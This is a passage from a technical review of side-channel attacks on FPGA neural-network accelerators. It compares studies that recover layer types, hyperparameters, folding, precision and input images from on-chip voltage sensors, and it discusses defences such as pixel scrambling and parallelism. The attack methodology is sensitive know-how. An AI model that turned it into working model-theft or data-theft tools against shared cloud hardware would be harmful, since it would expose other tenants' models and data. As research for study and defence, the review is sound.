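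A single ring oscillator reached 73.17% accuracy on this task, and 15 reached 95.34%. Some cloud providers reject circuits that contain a loop made only of logic, so the researchers also tried replacing one inverter in the loop with a latch or a flip-flop. These versions worked about as well, reaching 97.14% with a latch and 95.84% with a flip-flop.

### Labelling each segment

The attacker next classifies each segment as a convolution, fully connected or pooling layer. Segments differ in length, so the researchers used a program to calculate hundreds of statistics from each segment's readings, and kept the 28 that differed most reliably between layers. The five best include the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares. Both grow with segment length, so they reflect the layer's duration as well as its power use. When the researchers instead padded the segments to equal length and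 gave the classifiers the raw readings, accuracy fell below 40%.

Once the layer type is known, separate classifiers infer each hyperparameter. Profiling used 30 differently configured variants of AlexNet, a published network with five convolution layers. Kernel widths ranged from 1 to 13, strides from 1 to 5, numbers of filters from 64 to 8,192 and numbers of neurons from 64 to 4,096. The classifiers can only choose among values that occurred in profiling. If a victim's layer had 200 filters and no profiled layer did, the attack could at best give a nearby number.

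The researchers compared eight kinds of classifier. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in per cent:

| Property | XGBoost | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer type | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Number of neurons | 93.3 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 35.0 |
| Kernel width | 94.3 | 91.4 | 57.1 | 37.1 |
| Number of filters | 94.9 | 71.4 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
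| Stride | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Activation function | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |

All four classifiers were good at recognizing layer types and activation functions (the non-linear steps after layers), but their accuracy on the number of filters ranged from 31.4% to 94.9%. They all used the same 28 statistics, so the information about filters is evidently in those statistics but hard to extract. The researchers chose XGBoost for the full attack because of its results on these test data, so its accuracy on new data may be somewhat lower.

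### How much of each network the attack recovered

For the full attack, Zhang and colleagues tested a network of five fully connected layers, AlexNet, and VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19 with 16 layers of weights. Their accuracy figure counts every layer type and every hyperparameter as one element. The sequences they print allow a separate count for each, leaving out activation functions:

| Victim | Layer types correct | Hyperparameters correct | Reported accuracy |
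|---|---|---|---|
| Five fully connected layers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| AlexNet | 11 of 11 | 21 of 24 | 91.43% |
| VGG-16 | 21 of 21 | 48 of 52 | 94.52% |

The paper describes the percentages as averages over 20 traces, but they exactly match the single best sequence printed for each network, so typical results may have been worse. The VGG-16 result also includes a correction step that uses rules such as "the stride cannot exceed the kernel width". Before this step, the accuracy was 91.78%.

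A few wrong hyperparameters can leave many layers partly wrong. In AlexNet, the attack inferred 128 filters instead of 96 in the first convolution layer, a 3 by 3 kernel instead of 5 by 5 in the second, and a stride of 2 instead of 1 in the third, leaving only two of the five convolution layers fully correct. In VGG-16, nine of the 13 convolution layers were fully correct.

An attacker could have caught some of these errors with the arithmetic above. With the wrong kernel size and the wrong number of input channels, AlexNet's second convolution would need 9 × 128 = 1,152 multiplications per output value instead of 25 × 96 = 2,400. An attacker who knew the accelerator's throughput would notice that the layer took about twice as long as those parameters predict.

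The VGG-16 result is the best evidence that the method works on a network it was not trained on, because all the profiling networks were variants of AlexNet. However, the researchers shrank the fully connected layers of this VGG-16 from the standard 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons to 512, 256 and 128. The attack also cannot recover connections that skip layers, such as those in ResNet-18.

To test how useful the stolen design was, the researchers trained the original and recovered versions of AlexNet from scratch on small photographs in 200 categories. The top prediction was correct for 31% of test images with the original and 24% with the recovered version. The correct category was among the top five predictions for 57% of images with the original and 55% with the recovered version.

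The attack recovers no weights, so its result is not a copy of the victim's trained network. The researchers tried to infer weights in a preliminary test on a tiny binarized network, but the accuracy was below 50%. They also did not compare the recovered AlexNet with a design that an attacker could have picked without traces, such as the original AlexNet, which has been public since 2012.

### Instructions on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator

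In the same year, Tian and colleagues attacked the VTA, which has four main instructions. LOAD and STORE move data, GEMM multiplies matrices, and ALU performs simpler operations such as addition and pooling. The compiler arranges these instructions in groups, and one layer may take several groups. The attacker therefore has to work out which layers the instruction groups visible in the trace belong to.

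The victim and a TDC ran at 120 MHz on a ZC706 board, with one sensor reading every five clock cycles. The researchers first ran short test programs for loading and storing, addition, and matrix multiplication. The averaged traces of these programs had clearly different shapes, which varied with the matrix sizes but changed little with the input values.

For matrix multiplication, they linked three features of the trace to three dimensions:

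| Dimension | Feature of the trace |
|---|---|
| Number of output channels | Interval between valleys, which grows linearly |
| Number of input channels | Number of peaks |
| Number of inputs processed together | Depth of the voltage drop |

An attacker could read approximate matrix sizes from these features and use them to infer the size of a convolution, since the VTA carries out convolutions as matrix multiplications. But the researchers established the relationships with small matrices, varying the number of output channels from 4 to 16, while real layers have hundreds. The test programs also did not load, calculate and store at the same time, as the VTA can, and this overlap makes real traces harder to interpret.

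With this feature switched on, they recorded the start of four convolutions from ResNet-18. These are the same four sizes that the earlier duration example could not separate. The table shows the average difference between peak and valley in the sensor readings:

| Output width | Filters | Peak-to-valley difference |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 64 | 4.72 |
| 28 | 128 | 5.07 |
| 14 | 256 | 7.88 |
| 7 | 512 | 13.30 |

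The pattern of peaks also differed, so the traces contained information that the total duration does not. In the test programs, the depth mostly followed the number of inputs processed together, which is presumably the same for all four layers here, so depth is not a direct measure of layer size. How the compiler divides each layer into blocks probably matters too, and an attacker would need reference traces from the same compiler and accelerator.

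The researchers also compared ResNet-18 with MobileNet, another published image classifier. The VTA ran 16 of ResNet-18's 18 layers in 307 instruction groups and 26 of MobileNet's 28 layers in 210 groups. The ARM processor ran the other two layers of each network, so those layers produced no VTA instructions to detect. Traces from the first and last layers that the VTA ran differed clearly between the two networks, and the researchers propose identifying a network by comparing its traces with stored ones.

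They judged these differences from graphs and gave no success rate. Each graph is an average of 50 traces of one instruction group, so by their formula an attacker would need 50 × 307 = 15,350 runs to record all of ResNet-18. A busy image service might process that many images in a day. The images can differ, so this requirement is easier to meet than that of Moini and colleagues, who needed repeated images.

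### The attack on Amazon's cloud

Two years later, most of the group returned to the VTA and ran it on Amazon's F1 service for *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs* (Tian, Moini and colleagues, 2023). They also tested two simpler circuits built from the FPGA maker's templates: a systolic array, which multiplies matrices in a grid of small units, and a vector adder. As in Moini and colleagues' test on F1, they loaded both the sensor and the victim themselves. They ran one accelerator at a time.

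A cloud attacker doesn't know when the victim's accelerator will start, and on-chip memory is too small to record continuously. The researchers' sensor therefore stores only readings below a threshold, each with a time stamp. They set the threshold to the average reading measured while the accelerator was idle. This leaves out most of the random fluctuations above the average and allows a much longer recording.

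The long recordings showed two large voltage drops for the VTA, the first when the host computer started sending data to the FPGA and the second when the calculation began. The calculation took only tens of thousands of clock cycles, but the preparation took 190 million, or about 1.5 seconds. The researchers therefore built a trigger that waits for the first drop and then the second before it records every reading. The attacker has to find suitable trigger thresholds by trial and error.

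The trace recorded with this trigger looked very similar to one recorded with a wire between the victim and the sensor. The researchers state that it is enough to reveal the matrix multiplication's dimensions with a method like the one from 2021. They do not report how often the recovered dimensions were right, and they did not reconstruct a complete layer or a network.

Results for the other circuits were weaker. The systolic array's large voltage drops came from data moving between the circuit and the provider's interface. The vector adder used so little power that its activity could not be distinguished from noise.

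The preparation time could help identify the type of accelerator, as it was over 100 times longer for the VTA than for the other two with matrices of the same size. But it is a poor guide to the size of the calculation. Multiplying an 8×256 matrix by a 256×256 matrix takes 32 times as many multiplications as multiplying a 16×32 matrix by a 32×32 matrix, but the VTA's preparation for the larger calculation took only about a ninth as long.

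### Reading the whole sequence from one trace

Cutting a trace into segments fails if the accelerator leaves no clear gap between layers. *Mercury* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this step by using methods from speech recognition, which has the similar problem of finding words in continuous sound. It targets NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, which can configure the next layer while the current one is still running.

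A neural network assigns a layer label or a "blank" to each part of the trace, without the attacker having to mark where each layer begins. A decoding step then merges repeated labels and removes the blanks. For example, "convolution, convolution, blank, pooling, pooling" becomes "convolution, pooling".

The researchers trained and tested the method on 160 randomly generated networks of 2 to 16 layers. They used 12 labels for convolutions, covering four kernel widths and three numbers of filters, and one label each for pooling, fully connected, activation and softmax layers (softmax turns the final outputs into probabilities). All fully connected layers had the same label, so the attack did not recover how many neurons each had.

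The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the sequence, divided by its true length. The better of two versions had a test error of 0.02 when the victim networks processed handwritten digits and 0.16 when they processed small colour photographs. An error of 0.16 means about one or two mistakes in a ten-layer network. The abstract gives an error below 1%, but the lowest error in the detailed results is 0.01, on the training data. The paper also does not make clear whether the test traces came from networks absent from training. If they came from the same 160 networks, the method might partly be recognizing whole networks from training.

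### Recognition, labelling and reconstruction

These results involve three tasks of very different difficulty, although papers often describe them all as extracting or stealing a network's architecture. Recognizing a known network only requires choosing the closest match from a list. With two equally likely candidates, as in Tian and colleagues' comparison, a random guess is right half the time. Meyers treats recognition as a separate problem and proposes using power fingerprints to identify known models remotely.

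To label layer types, an attacker chooses from a handful of options for each layer, and this works for networks the attacker has never seen. Recovering exact sizes is much harder because the possibilities multiply. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker trying to guess VGG-16's structure faces 5.4 × 10¹² possibilities.

| Study | Recognizing a known network | Labelling layer types | Recovering sizes | Networks used |
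|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | All correct in the printed sequences | 21 of 24 for AlexNet, 48 of 52 for VGG-16 | 30 for profiling, 3 as victims |
| Tian and colleagues, 2021 | Visible differences, no success rate | Three kinds of instruction, no success rate | Approximate matrix sizes, no success rate | 2 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | Not tested | Not tested | Matrix sizes for the VTA, no success rate | None, only single operations |
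| Yan and colleagues | Not tested separately | Error of 0.02 to 0.16, including convolution sizes | 12 kinds of convolution only | 160 |

Only Zhang and colleagues report recovering most layer sizes of a network from a family they had not profiled, and each size still had to match a value from profiling. No attack in these studies recovered every layer size in a convolutional network that was clearly new to the attacker.

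Later papers have misstated these differences. Sanjaya and colleagues write that Zhang and colleagues attacked networks on cloud FPGA instances, but the experiments took place on a local ZedBoard. The experiments on F1 came from the 2023 paper, which recovered much less of the network. Yan and colleagues understate the attack by Zhang and colleagues when they write that it was only tested on layers and did not recover a whole network.

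Zhang and colleagues' segmentation also depends on the accelerator finishing one layer before it starts the next. When they ran five image classifications at once, segmentation was still 95.42% accurate. They left accelerators that run different layers at the same time to future work. FINN circuits run layers this way, and their folding settings also change how long each layer takes.

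## Inferring folding and neuron counts

An attacker needs the accelerator's throughput to infer a layer's size from its duration. On the VTA, all layers share the same multipliers, but in a FINN circuit the designer decides how much hardware each layer gets. To count the neurons in a FINN layer, the attacker must therefore also work out how much hardware it uses.

### What folding does to a layer

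Suppose a layer has 64 neurons. With 64 physical units, the circuit can calculate all of them in one pass. With 16 units, each unit does the work of four neurons in turn, which takes four passes, and with four units it takes 16. A smaller layer can produce some of the same numbers:

| Neurons | Physical units | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 |
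| 16 | 4 | 4 |

If an attacker knows only that a layer takes four passes, the layer could have 64 neurons computed 16 at a time or 16 neurons computed four at a time. The number of active units affects the power use, but knowing only that 16 units are active also leaves both neuron counts possible, because the layer could take four passes or one.

A designer can fold a neuron's inputs as well. Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *FINN*, the paper that introduced the tool, call the physical units processing elements. Each has a number of lanes, and each lane handles one input at a time. If a layer has X neurons with Y inputs each, and runs on P processing elements with S lanes each, it takes

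F = (X/P) · (Y/S) cycles.

The neuron fold, X/P, is the number of neurons divided by the number of processing elements. The synapse fold, Y/S, is the number of inputs per neuron divided by the number of lanes per processing element. Multiplying the two folds gives the number of cycles, so six neurons with four inputs each, on three processing elements with two lanes each, take (6/3) · (4/2) = 4 cycles. A convolution layer repeats this calculation for every pixel of its output.

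The number of processing elements should divide the number of neurons in a layer evenly. *Folding Factor Constraints*, a page of FINN's documentation, lists the rules for each type of layer. A layer of 64 neurons, for instance, can run on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 processing elements, so an attacker who knows that the victim used FINN has few options to consider.

### Why time and power mislead in a FINN circuit

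In FINN's pipeline, each layer starts as soon as the previous layer starts producing output, and the next image can enter once the first layer finishes the current one. When images arrive in quick succession, the layers work on different images at the same time.

The slowest layer limits how many images per second the pipeline can process. Umuroglu and colleagues therefore recommend allocating hardware so that every layer takes about the same number of cycles. This balancing undermines the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which relies partly on larger layers running longer.

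Umuroglu and colleagues built two networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 256 neurons in each of its three hidden layers and the other with 1,024. They made two versions of each, one for maximum speed and one to process at least 9,000 images per second. All four ran at 200 MHz.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Version | Cycles for the second hidden layer | Time per image | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
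| 256 | Maximum speed | 16 | 0.31 µs | 7.3 W |
| 256 | Fixed rate | 16,384 | 240 µs | 0.4 W |
| 1,024 | Maximum speed | 128 | 2.44 µs | 8.8 W |
| 1,024 | Fixed rate | 16,384 | 282 µs | 0.8 W |

The smaller network's fixed-rate version took nearly 800 times as long as its fast version and used about an eighteenth of the power, although both have the same neurons. The larger network's second hidden layer has 16 times as many weights as the smaller network's, but at the fixed rate both layers took the same number of cycles because the larger one had 16 times as much parallel hardware. The larger network used twice as much power at that rate, so an attacker can learn more from time and power together than from either alone.

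### Recovering the folding first

In 2022, Meyers, Dennis Gnad and Mehdi Tahoori published an attack that recovers the folding before the number of neurons. They attacked four fully connected networks for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for small colour images. The fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons each. They built each network with several foldings, which gave 26 combinations.

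The researchers used one Pynq-Z1 board for profiling and a second as the target. The accelerator ran at 100 MHz and five TDCs at 200 MHz. The researchers used signals from the accelerator to split the traces by layer, after finding that Zhang and colleagues' segmentation method also worked, with occasional small errors. Because the layers overlap in time, each segment still contained activity from neighbouring layers.

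A folded layer repeats similar work in each pass, which leaves a repeating pattern in the trace. To detect it, the researchers used the same software as Zhang and colleagues to calculate 794 statistics from each piece of the trace, and kept ten. These included Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the readings vary at a given frequency. The researchers then inferred the folding with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that decides by majority vote. In cross-validation on the profiling board, the forest was right 100% of the time with the ten statistics and 89% with the raw readings.

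The researchers trained this classifier on the networks with 20 and 64 neurons per layer. On the target board at room temperature, it identified the folding with 99% to 100% accuracy for the networks with 20, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, and with 98% accuracy for the one with 16. The training data did not include the 16- and 32-neuron networks, but every folding they used also occurred in the 64-neuron network.

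The same classifier was right only 36% of the time on the convolutional network. After the researchers added traces from that network to the training data, accuracy on the target board rose to 100%.

### From folding to the number of neurons

The number of neurons in a layer is the neuron fold multiplied by the number of processing elements. If the attacker knows that a layer is folded four times, candidates of 16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons correspond to 4, 5, 8 and 16 processing elements. More processing elements cause more switching in each cycle, so these candidates should differ in power use. If the attacker doesn't know the fold, 16 processing elements could implement 16 neurons without folding, 32 folded twice or 64 folded four times.

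Meyers and colleagues compared three ways of training a classifier to infer the number of neurons. The table gives its accuracy on folded layers:

| Training data | Profiling board | Target board |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolded layers only | 48% | 44% |
| Layers with various foldings | 85% | 79% |
| Only layers with the victim's folding | 100% | 100% |

The classifier in the first row followed Zhang and colleagues' approach. It was perfect on unfolded layers with 16, 20 or 32 neurons, but on folded layers its accuracy was only slightly above the one third expected from guessing among three sizes.

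The thesis presents the result as an improvement from 44% to 100%. Much of that gain comes from including folded layers in the training data, which raises accuracy to 79%. Identifying the folding first adds the remaining 21 percentage points. The 100% figure depends on the attacker identifying the folding correctly, but the folding classifier was accurate enough that this makes little difference.

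With ten statistics, both classifiers were less accurate on the second board, the target, than on the profiling board. Accuracy fell from 85% to 56% for the classifier trained on various foldings and from 100% to 83% for the classifier for a known folding. With 30 statistics, accuracy on the target rose to the 79% and 100% in the table. Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack on a second board, where its accuracy might also have fallen.

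### How far the neuron counts generalize

Meyers and colleagues show the 100% result only for layers folded four times, with four candidate sizes. Like Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, theirs cannot predict a size that was not profiled.

The networks were also small, whereas AlexNet has fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons. If an attacker knew only that such a layer was folded four times and had at most 4,096 neurons, there would be 1,024 possible sizes. At the top of that range, consecutive sizes would differ by one processing element in about a thousand, which a voltage sensor could hardly detect. Designers tend to choose round numbers, so an attacker could try those first, but would still have to profile each one. The attack also assumes that the attacker has profiled a network with the same number of layers as the victim's.

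The folding may have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers generally used the same factor for the neuron fold and the synapse fold. FINN's formula then gives 4 · 4 = 16 cycles for a fully connected layer folded four times and 64 for one folded eight times, regardless of the number of neurons, so duration alone could reveal the folding. This would explain why the classifier worked on network sizes it had not been trained on, and why it failed on the convolutional network, which repeats the calculation for every output pixel.

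A designer can choose the neuron fold and synapse fold separately. For example, a layer that takes 16 cycles could have a neuron fold of 2 and a synapse fold of 8. The researchers think that an attacker could recover the synapse fold too, but did not try. They also gave every hidden layer of a network the same number of processing elements. In a network whose layers differ in size, FINN's balancing would usually give neighbouring layers different foldings, and their patterns would overlap in the trace.

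### Recovering numerical precision as well

*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) infers both the folding and the quantization, meaning the number of bits the accelerator uses for its values. An attacker needs to know this number to extract the weights. The attack used an on-chip TDC as its sensor, and the sensor and accelerator both ran at 100 MHz on a PYNQ-Z2 board.

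The victim network, for handwritten digits, had three convolution layers and two fully connected layers. The researchers built eight versions of it in FINN, combining four levels of parallelism with 4-bit or 6-bit precision. (They call the highest level of parallelism "folding 8×", whereas Meyers uses 8× for a layer with an eighth as many processing elements as neurons.) They recorded 800 traces of each version, 6,400 in all, and used 5,120 for training and the rest for testing.

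The accelerator processed images in batches. The researchers discarded the start of each recording, when the pipeline was still filling, and kept 129,000 readings, or about 1.3 milliseconds, enough to cover the slowest layer of the slowest version. All the layers were active during this time, and the board's processor was running Linux, which added noise.

Instead of calculating hundreds of statistics, they used principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the weighted sums of the readings that vary most from trace to trace, so a few dozen numbers can replace the 129,000 readings. One random forest then inferred the folding from these numbers, and another inferred the precision. The table compares this with the statistics that Meyers and colleagues used, averaged over the eight versions:

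| Method | Folding | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Statistics, one trace | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| PCA, one trace | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| PCA, four traces averaged | 100% | 99.9% |

With one trace, PCA was better for folding but worse for precision. Averaging four traces made both results nearly perfect, even though each trace came from a different image.

The main advantage of PCA is speed. Preparing the attack took 4.6 hours of computing with the statistics and less than 20 seconds with PCA. Analysing one new trace took nearly two minutes with the statistics and 0.4 seconds with PCA. These times exclude recording the traces, and the attacker still has to build each version of the accelerator and record hundreds of labelled traces from it. PCA would also save less time on short traces, such as those Meyers and colleagues show, which are only a few hundred readings long.

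Lomet and colleagues consider their attack more realistic because an attacker is unlikely to start recording just as the pipeline begins to fill. But their recordings began when the accelerator started, and they removed the same number of readings from each. Traces of the same version therefore began at about the same point in the repeating pattern. PCA treats each position in the trace as a separate variable, so it might do worse if the recording started at a random moment.

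The study describes only one board, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would work on another chip. The attacker also already knows the victim's network and only has to identify which of eight versions is running. The study adds precision to the list of properties that an attacker can recover, but does not show whether the method would help count the neurons in an unknown network.

### Folding and input leakage

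Folding also affects how much information a circuit leaks about its input. Liu and colleagues used their electromagnetic probe to compare three foldings of the same ten-category FINN network.

| Folding | Category recovered | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

More folding made the attack less accurate, but the most folded version was 13 times slower than the least folded one. The accuracies are not fully comparable, because the signal from the most folded version appeared at a different place on the board and the researchers had to move the probe there. An on-chip sensor measures the shared supply voltage instead, so folding might affect its readings differently.

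Weights can be harder to extract from a highly parallel circuit. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the signal from one processing element almost disappeared when more than 16 ran at once.

Liu and colleagues also built four versions of the network that had the same folding but used different parts of the FPGA for memory and arithmetic. A classifier trained on 1,000 traces of each version told the four apart with 100% accuracy. An attacker would need to know which version was running, because a model trained to recover image categories from one version was right only about 10% to 15% of the time on another.

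## What the attacks need to know about the victim's design

Every attack relies on some facts about the victim's design, though a classifier that works on only one version of a circuit is an extreme case. The table compares attacks that used on-chip sensors. "Learned" means that a model infers the relationship from profiling traces, so the attacker does not need to know it in advance.

| Attack | Start time | Clocks | Pixel order | Parallelism | Repeated inputs | Profiling device | Inputs or candidate networks |
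|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moini and colleagues, digits | Given | One clock for sensor and victim | Must be known | One kernel at a time | About 200 runs or more | Not needed | Mostly plain background |
| Huegle and colleagues, digits and clothes | Signal from the accelerator | Sensor twice as fast | Learned | Same as in profiling | Not needed | Needed | Images like those in training |
| Reibold and colleagues, speech | Signal from the accelerator | Sensor twice as fast | Learned | Same as in profiling | Not needed | Needed | Similar recordings, preferably of the same words |
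| Etim and colleagues, photographs | Assumed known | Sensor twice as fast | Must be known | One filter, with separate channels for true colours | At least two runs | Not needed | Known categories, for classification |
| Zhang and colleagues, layers | Detected by the sensor | Not critical | Not needed | One layer at a time | Not needed | Needed | Layer sizes that occurred in profiling |
| Tian and colleagues, VTA | Detected from voltage drops on Amazon F1 | One reading per five cycles was enough in 2021 | Not needed | Known accelerator and compiler | Many runs, but inputs can differ | Reference traces needed | Two known networks |
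| Meyers, folding and neurons | Signals from the accelerator | Sensor twice as fast | Not needed | Inferred | Not needed | Needed | Known foldings and layer sizes |
| Lomet and colleagues, folding and precision | Recording began with the accelerator | Same frequency | Not needed | Inferred | Not needed | Needed | Eight versions of one network |

Attackers can partly make up for not having a copy of the accelerator to profile by running the same input many times, and vice versa. Moini and colleagues averaged many runs and needed no copy. The attack by Huegle and colleagues needed only one run of the victim, but it required a copy.

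An attacker who uses a trained model must also guess what kind of input the victim processes. Etim and colleagues consider such a guess reasonable when the victim runs a standard public classifier. A company that sorts its own images into private categories would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have no suitable labels for training.

### Finding the start of an inference

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the sensor a start signal that a real attacker would not have. Etim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could watch for large data transfers on the PCIe bus, which connects the FPGA to the host computer. The sensor can instead wait for the voltage drop at the start of an inference, as in the tests on Amazon's service. Etim and colleagues say that no existing work has fully solved how to build a reliable trigger in a busy cloud.

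How exact the trigger must be depends on what the attacker is trying to recover. A layer lasts many clock cycles, so a trigger that is a few cycles early or late hardly affects an attack on the architecture. For an attack that takes one reading per pixel and averages over runs, a constant error is also harmless, because starting three cycles late only shifts the image by three pixels. An error that changes from run to run does more damage, because averaging then blurs the image. If the starting point varies over five cycles, each pixel is spread over five columns, which is wider than a typical pen stroke in these small images.

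At 120 MHz, one cycle takes 8.3 nanoseconds, so the trigger's timing has to be consistent to within about that much over thousands of runs. Aligning the recordings afterwards would be difficult, because a stroke changes the reading by about one stage of the delay chain or less, and noise hides a change that small in a single run.

Trained models tolerate more timing error. When Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on unaligned electromagnetic traces, it identified the correct image category 40.1% of the time. Shifting the traces into alignment raised this only to 43.8%. However, an oscilloscope had started each recording when the image entered the FPGA, so the traces were probably already close to aligned.

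### How many readings each value gets

In Moini and colleagues' experiments, one clock drove both the victim and the sensor, so every reading covered the same part of the victim's clock cycle. Separate tenants might use separate clocks. Even if those clocks ran at the same frequency, a reading could cover parts of two cycles and mix neighbouring pixels. If the frequencies differed, the attacker would have to know their ratio precisely, because an error of 1% adds up to almost eight pixels over the 784 cycles of a digit image.

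The 42 readings per output value in Etim and colleagues' experiment come from dividing the 2²⁰ readings that they recorded for half an image by the number of pixels in it:

1,048,576 / (112 · 224) ≈ 42 readings per pixel position

This is an upper limit, because the recording includes some activity before and after the convolution. The sensor took only two readings per victim clock cycle, so the 42 readings cover about 21 cycles. Most of the advantage therefore came from a circuit that took many cycles to produce each output value, whereas Moini and colleagues' circuit produced one per cycle. The slower circuit probably did its multiplications one after another.

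If the noise in successive readings is independent, one run with 42 readings per pixel reduces noise as much as 42 runs with one reading per pixel. Etim and colleagues defend the slow clock as standard practice, but their main precedent relies on a mistaken clock speed of 1 to 5 MHz for Moini and colleagues' victim, which ran at 50 to 120 MHz.

Etim and colleagues estimate that real accelerators in the cloud run at 100 to 300 MHz. The table shows how many readings per output value would remain at those speeds for a circuit like theirs, which takes 21 cycles per value, and for one that takes a single cycle.

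| Circuit and sensor | Victim at 25 MHz | Victim at 100 MHz | Victim at 300 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cycles per value, 50 MHz sensor | 42 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 cycle per value, 50 MHz sensor | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 cycle per value, 200 MHz sensor | 8 | 2 | 0.67 |

With the slower type of circuit, an attacker could make up for a 300 MHz clock by averaging about 12 times as many runs. If a circuit produced one output per cycle at that clock speed, a 50 MHz sensor would combine six neighbouring values in each reading. Repeated runs could help separate these values if the recordings started at different points, because two overlapping readings would differ only in the values at their ends. But subtracting one noisy reading from another increases the noise, so this would take many more runs.

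A faster sensor also helps less than the table suggests. In a TDC like Moini and colleagues', the signal travels for one clock cycle, which is a quarter as long at 200 MHz as at 50 MHz. A slowdown that changes the reading by four stages at 50 MHz would therefore change it by only one at 200 MHz.

A faster victim helps the attacker in one way, by shortening the recording. At 300 MHz, Etim and colleagues' circuit would process a photograph in 3.5 milliseconds instead of 42. The roughly 175,000 readings would fit in the sensor's buffer, so the victim would not have to process the photograph twice. Etim and colleagues' platform allows other clock speeds, but they have not tested any, and they call it an open question whether the attack can work at realistic speeds.

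### Scrambling the pixel order

Scrambling the pixel order, as Moini and colleagues propose, would hide where a stroke is but not how much of the image it covers. An attacker who can still tell which readings come from a stroke could count the stroke pixels, which might help to distinguish a 1 from an 8. The attacker could not learn the order for a new image from a profiling device, but could train a model to use features that do not depend on the order, such as the total power.

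The circuit would have to shuffle the pixel order thoroughly. Starting at a random pixel and then continuing in the usual order would add little overhead, but it would only shift the recovered picture. With a fully random order, the circuit would lose the benefit of the line buffer and have to fetch up to nine new pixels for each output value instead of one, which would take more time or require more memory ports.

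Scrambling would not hide the network's layers either, because the number of multiplications stays the same. The longer memory accesses might change the shape of the trace, but an attacker with a copy of the new circuit could profile the new traces too.

### When parallel units hide a value

When parallel units process unrelated values at the same time, they hide each value because the sensor measures only their combined effect on the voltage. Suppose a circuit processes eight 8-bit pixels at once and its power use follows the total number of 1s in them. The most common total is 32 out of 64 bits, which about a tenth of all possible combinations share. A perfect measurement of that total would still leave 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

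Brosch and colleagues studied this effect for an attacker who wants to steal the weights. In the circuit they modelled, several processing elements receive the same input value. Each multiplies it by a different weight and adds the product to a running total. The attacker tries to find the weight in one element, so the activity of the others counts as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = Var(P_target) / Var(P_others)

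where Var is the variance of the power use, P_target is the power used by the targeted element and P_others is the power used by the rest. If n elements vary equally and independently, the ratio is 1/(n − 1). It is 1 for two elements, 0.25 for five and 0.07 for 16.

Brosch and colleagues found that the signal almost disappears beyond 16 elements by running 10,000 simulations for each number of elements. They modeled an element's power use as the number of bits that change in its register. The simulations left out measurement noise, so they represent a best case for the attacker. The researchers then checked the equations they had derived by measuring a multiplication circuit on an FPGA.

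A low ratio slows the attack but does not make it impossible. With n equal and independent elements, the correlation between one element's power use and the total is 1/√n, or 0.25 for 16 elements. The number of traces needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, and therefore to n. An attacker stealing weights can collect those traces because the weights stay the same across inferences, but an attacker recovering an input may get only one trace of it.

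*Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou, 2025) uses parallelism to defend against weight theft. In the original circuit, each kernel multiplies several inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The redesigned circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from several output channels at once.

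They tested the first convolution layers of three networks on a PYNQ-Z2 board set up to imitate a shared FPGA, but do not say which sensor they used. The redesign reduced the attack's average success rate from 97.13% to 5.46%. The rate was still about 24% for LeNet-5, where only six channels could run in parallel, but fell below 4.5% for VGG-16 and MobileNet, which had 8 to 32 parallel channels. For these two networks, the attack ranked the correct value of each weight between 100th and 130th out of 256 on average. A random ranking would put it at about 128th.

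### Why the same parallelism may expose the input

A design that protects the weights could make the input easier to recover. In Zhu and colleagues' circuit, all the active multipliers process the same input value, so the multipliers that add noise when an attacker is stealing weights would add to the signal when the attacker is recovering the input. Each cycle's reading should also be easier to interpret, because it would depend mainly on the current pixel, the previous one and the running totals, rather than on up to 12 pixels as in the line-buffer circuit that processed the digits. Zhu and colleagues tested only weight theft, so this is a prediction.

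This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that less folded versions of a FINN network reveal more about the input's category. However, they changed two kinds of parallelism together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Adding processing elements should strengthen the input's signal, because more neurons use the same inputs at once, while adding lanes should blur the inputs, because each neuron handles more of them at once.

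Their measurements were also much finer than an on-chip sensor's. They held a magnetic probe near capacitors on the back of a ZCU104 board and recorded 2.5 billion samples per second, or 25 per cycle of the 100 MHz accelerator. The on-chip attacks on FINN circuits had one or two samples per cycle, so a co-tenant would probably recover fewer categories from the same network.

The four versions that Liu and colleagues built with the same folding used either ordinary lookup tables or the FPGA's dedicated blocks for memory and arithmetic. The table shows how often the classifier recovered the category from each:

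| Arithmetic | Memory in lookup tables | Memory in dedicated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Dedicated units | 38.1% | 39.6% |

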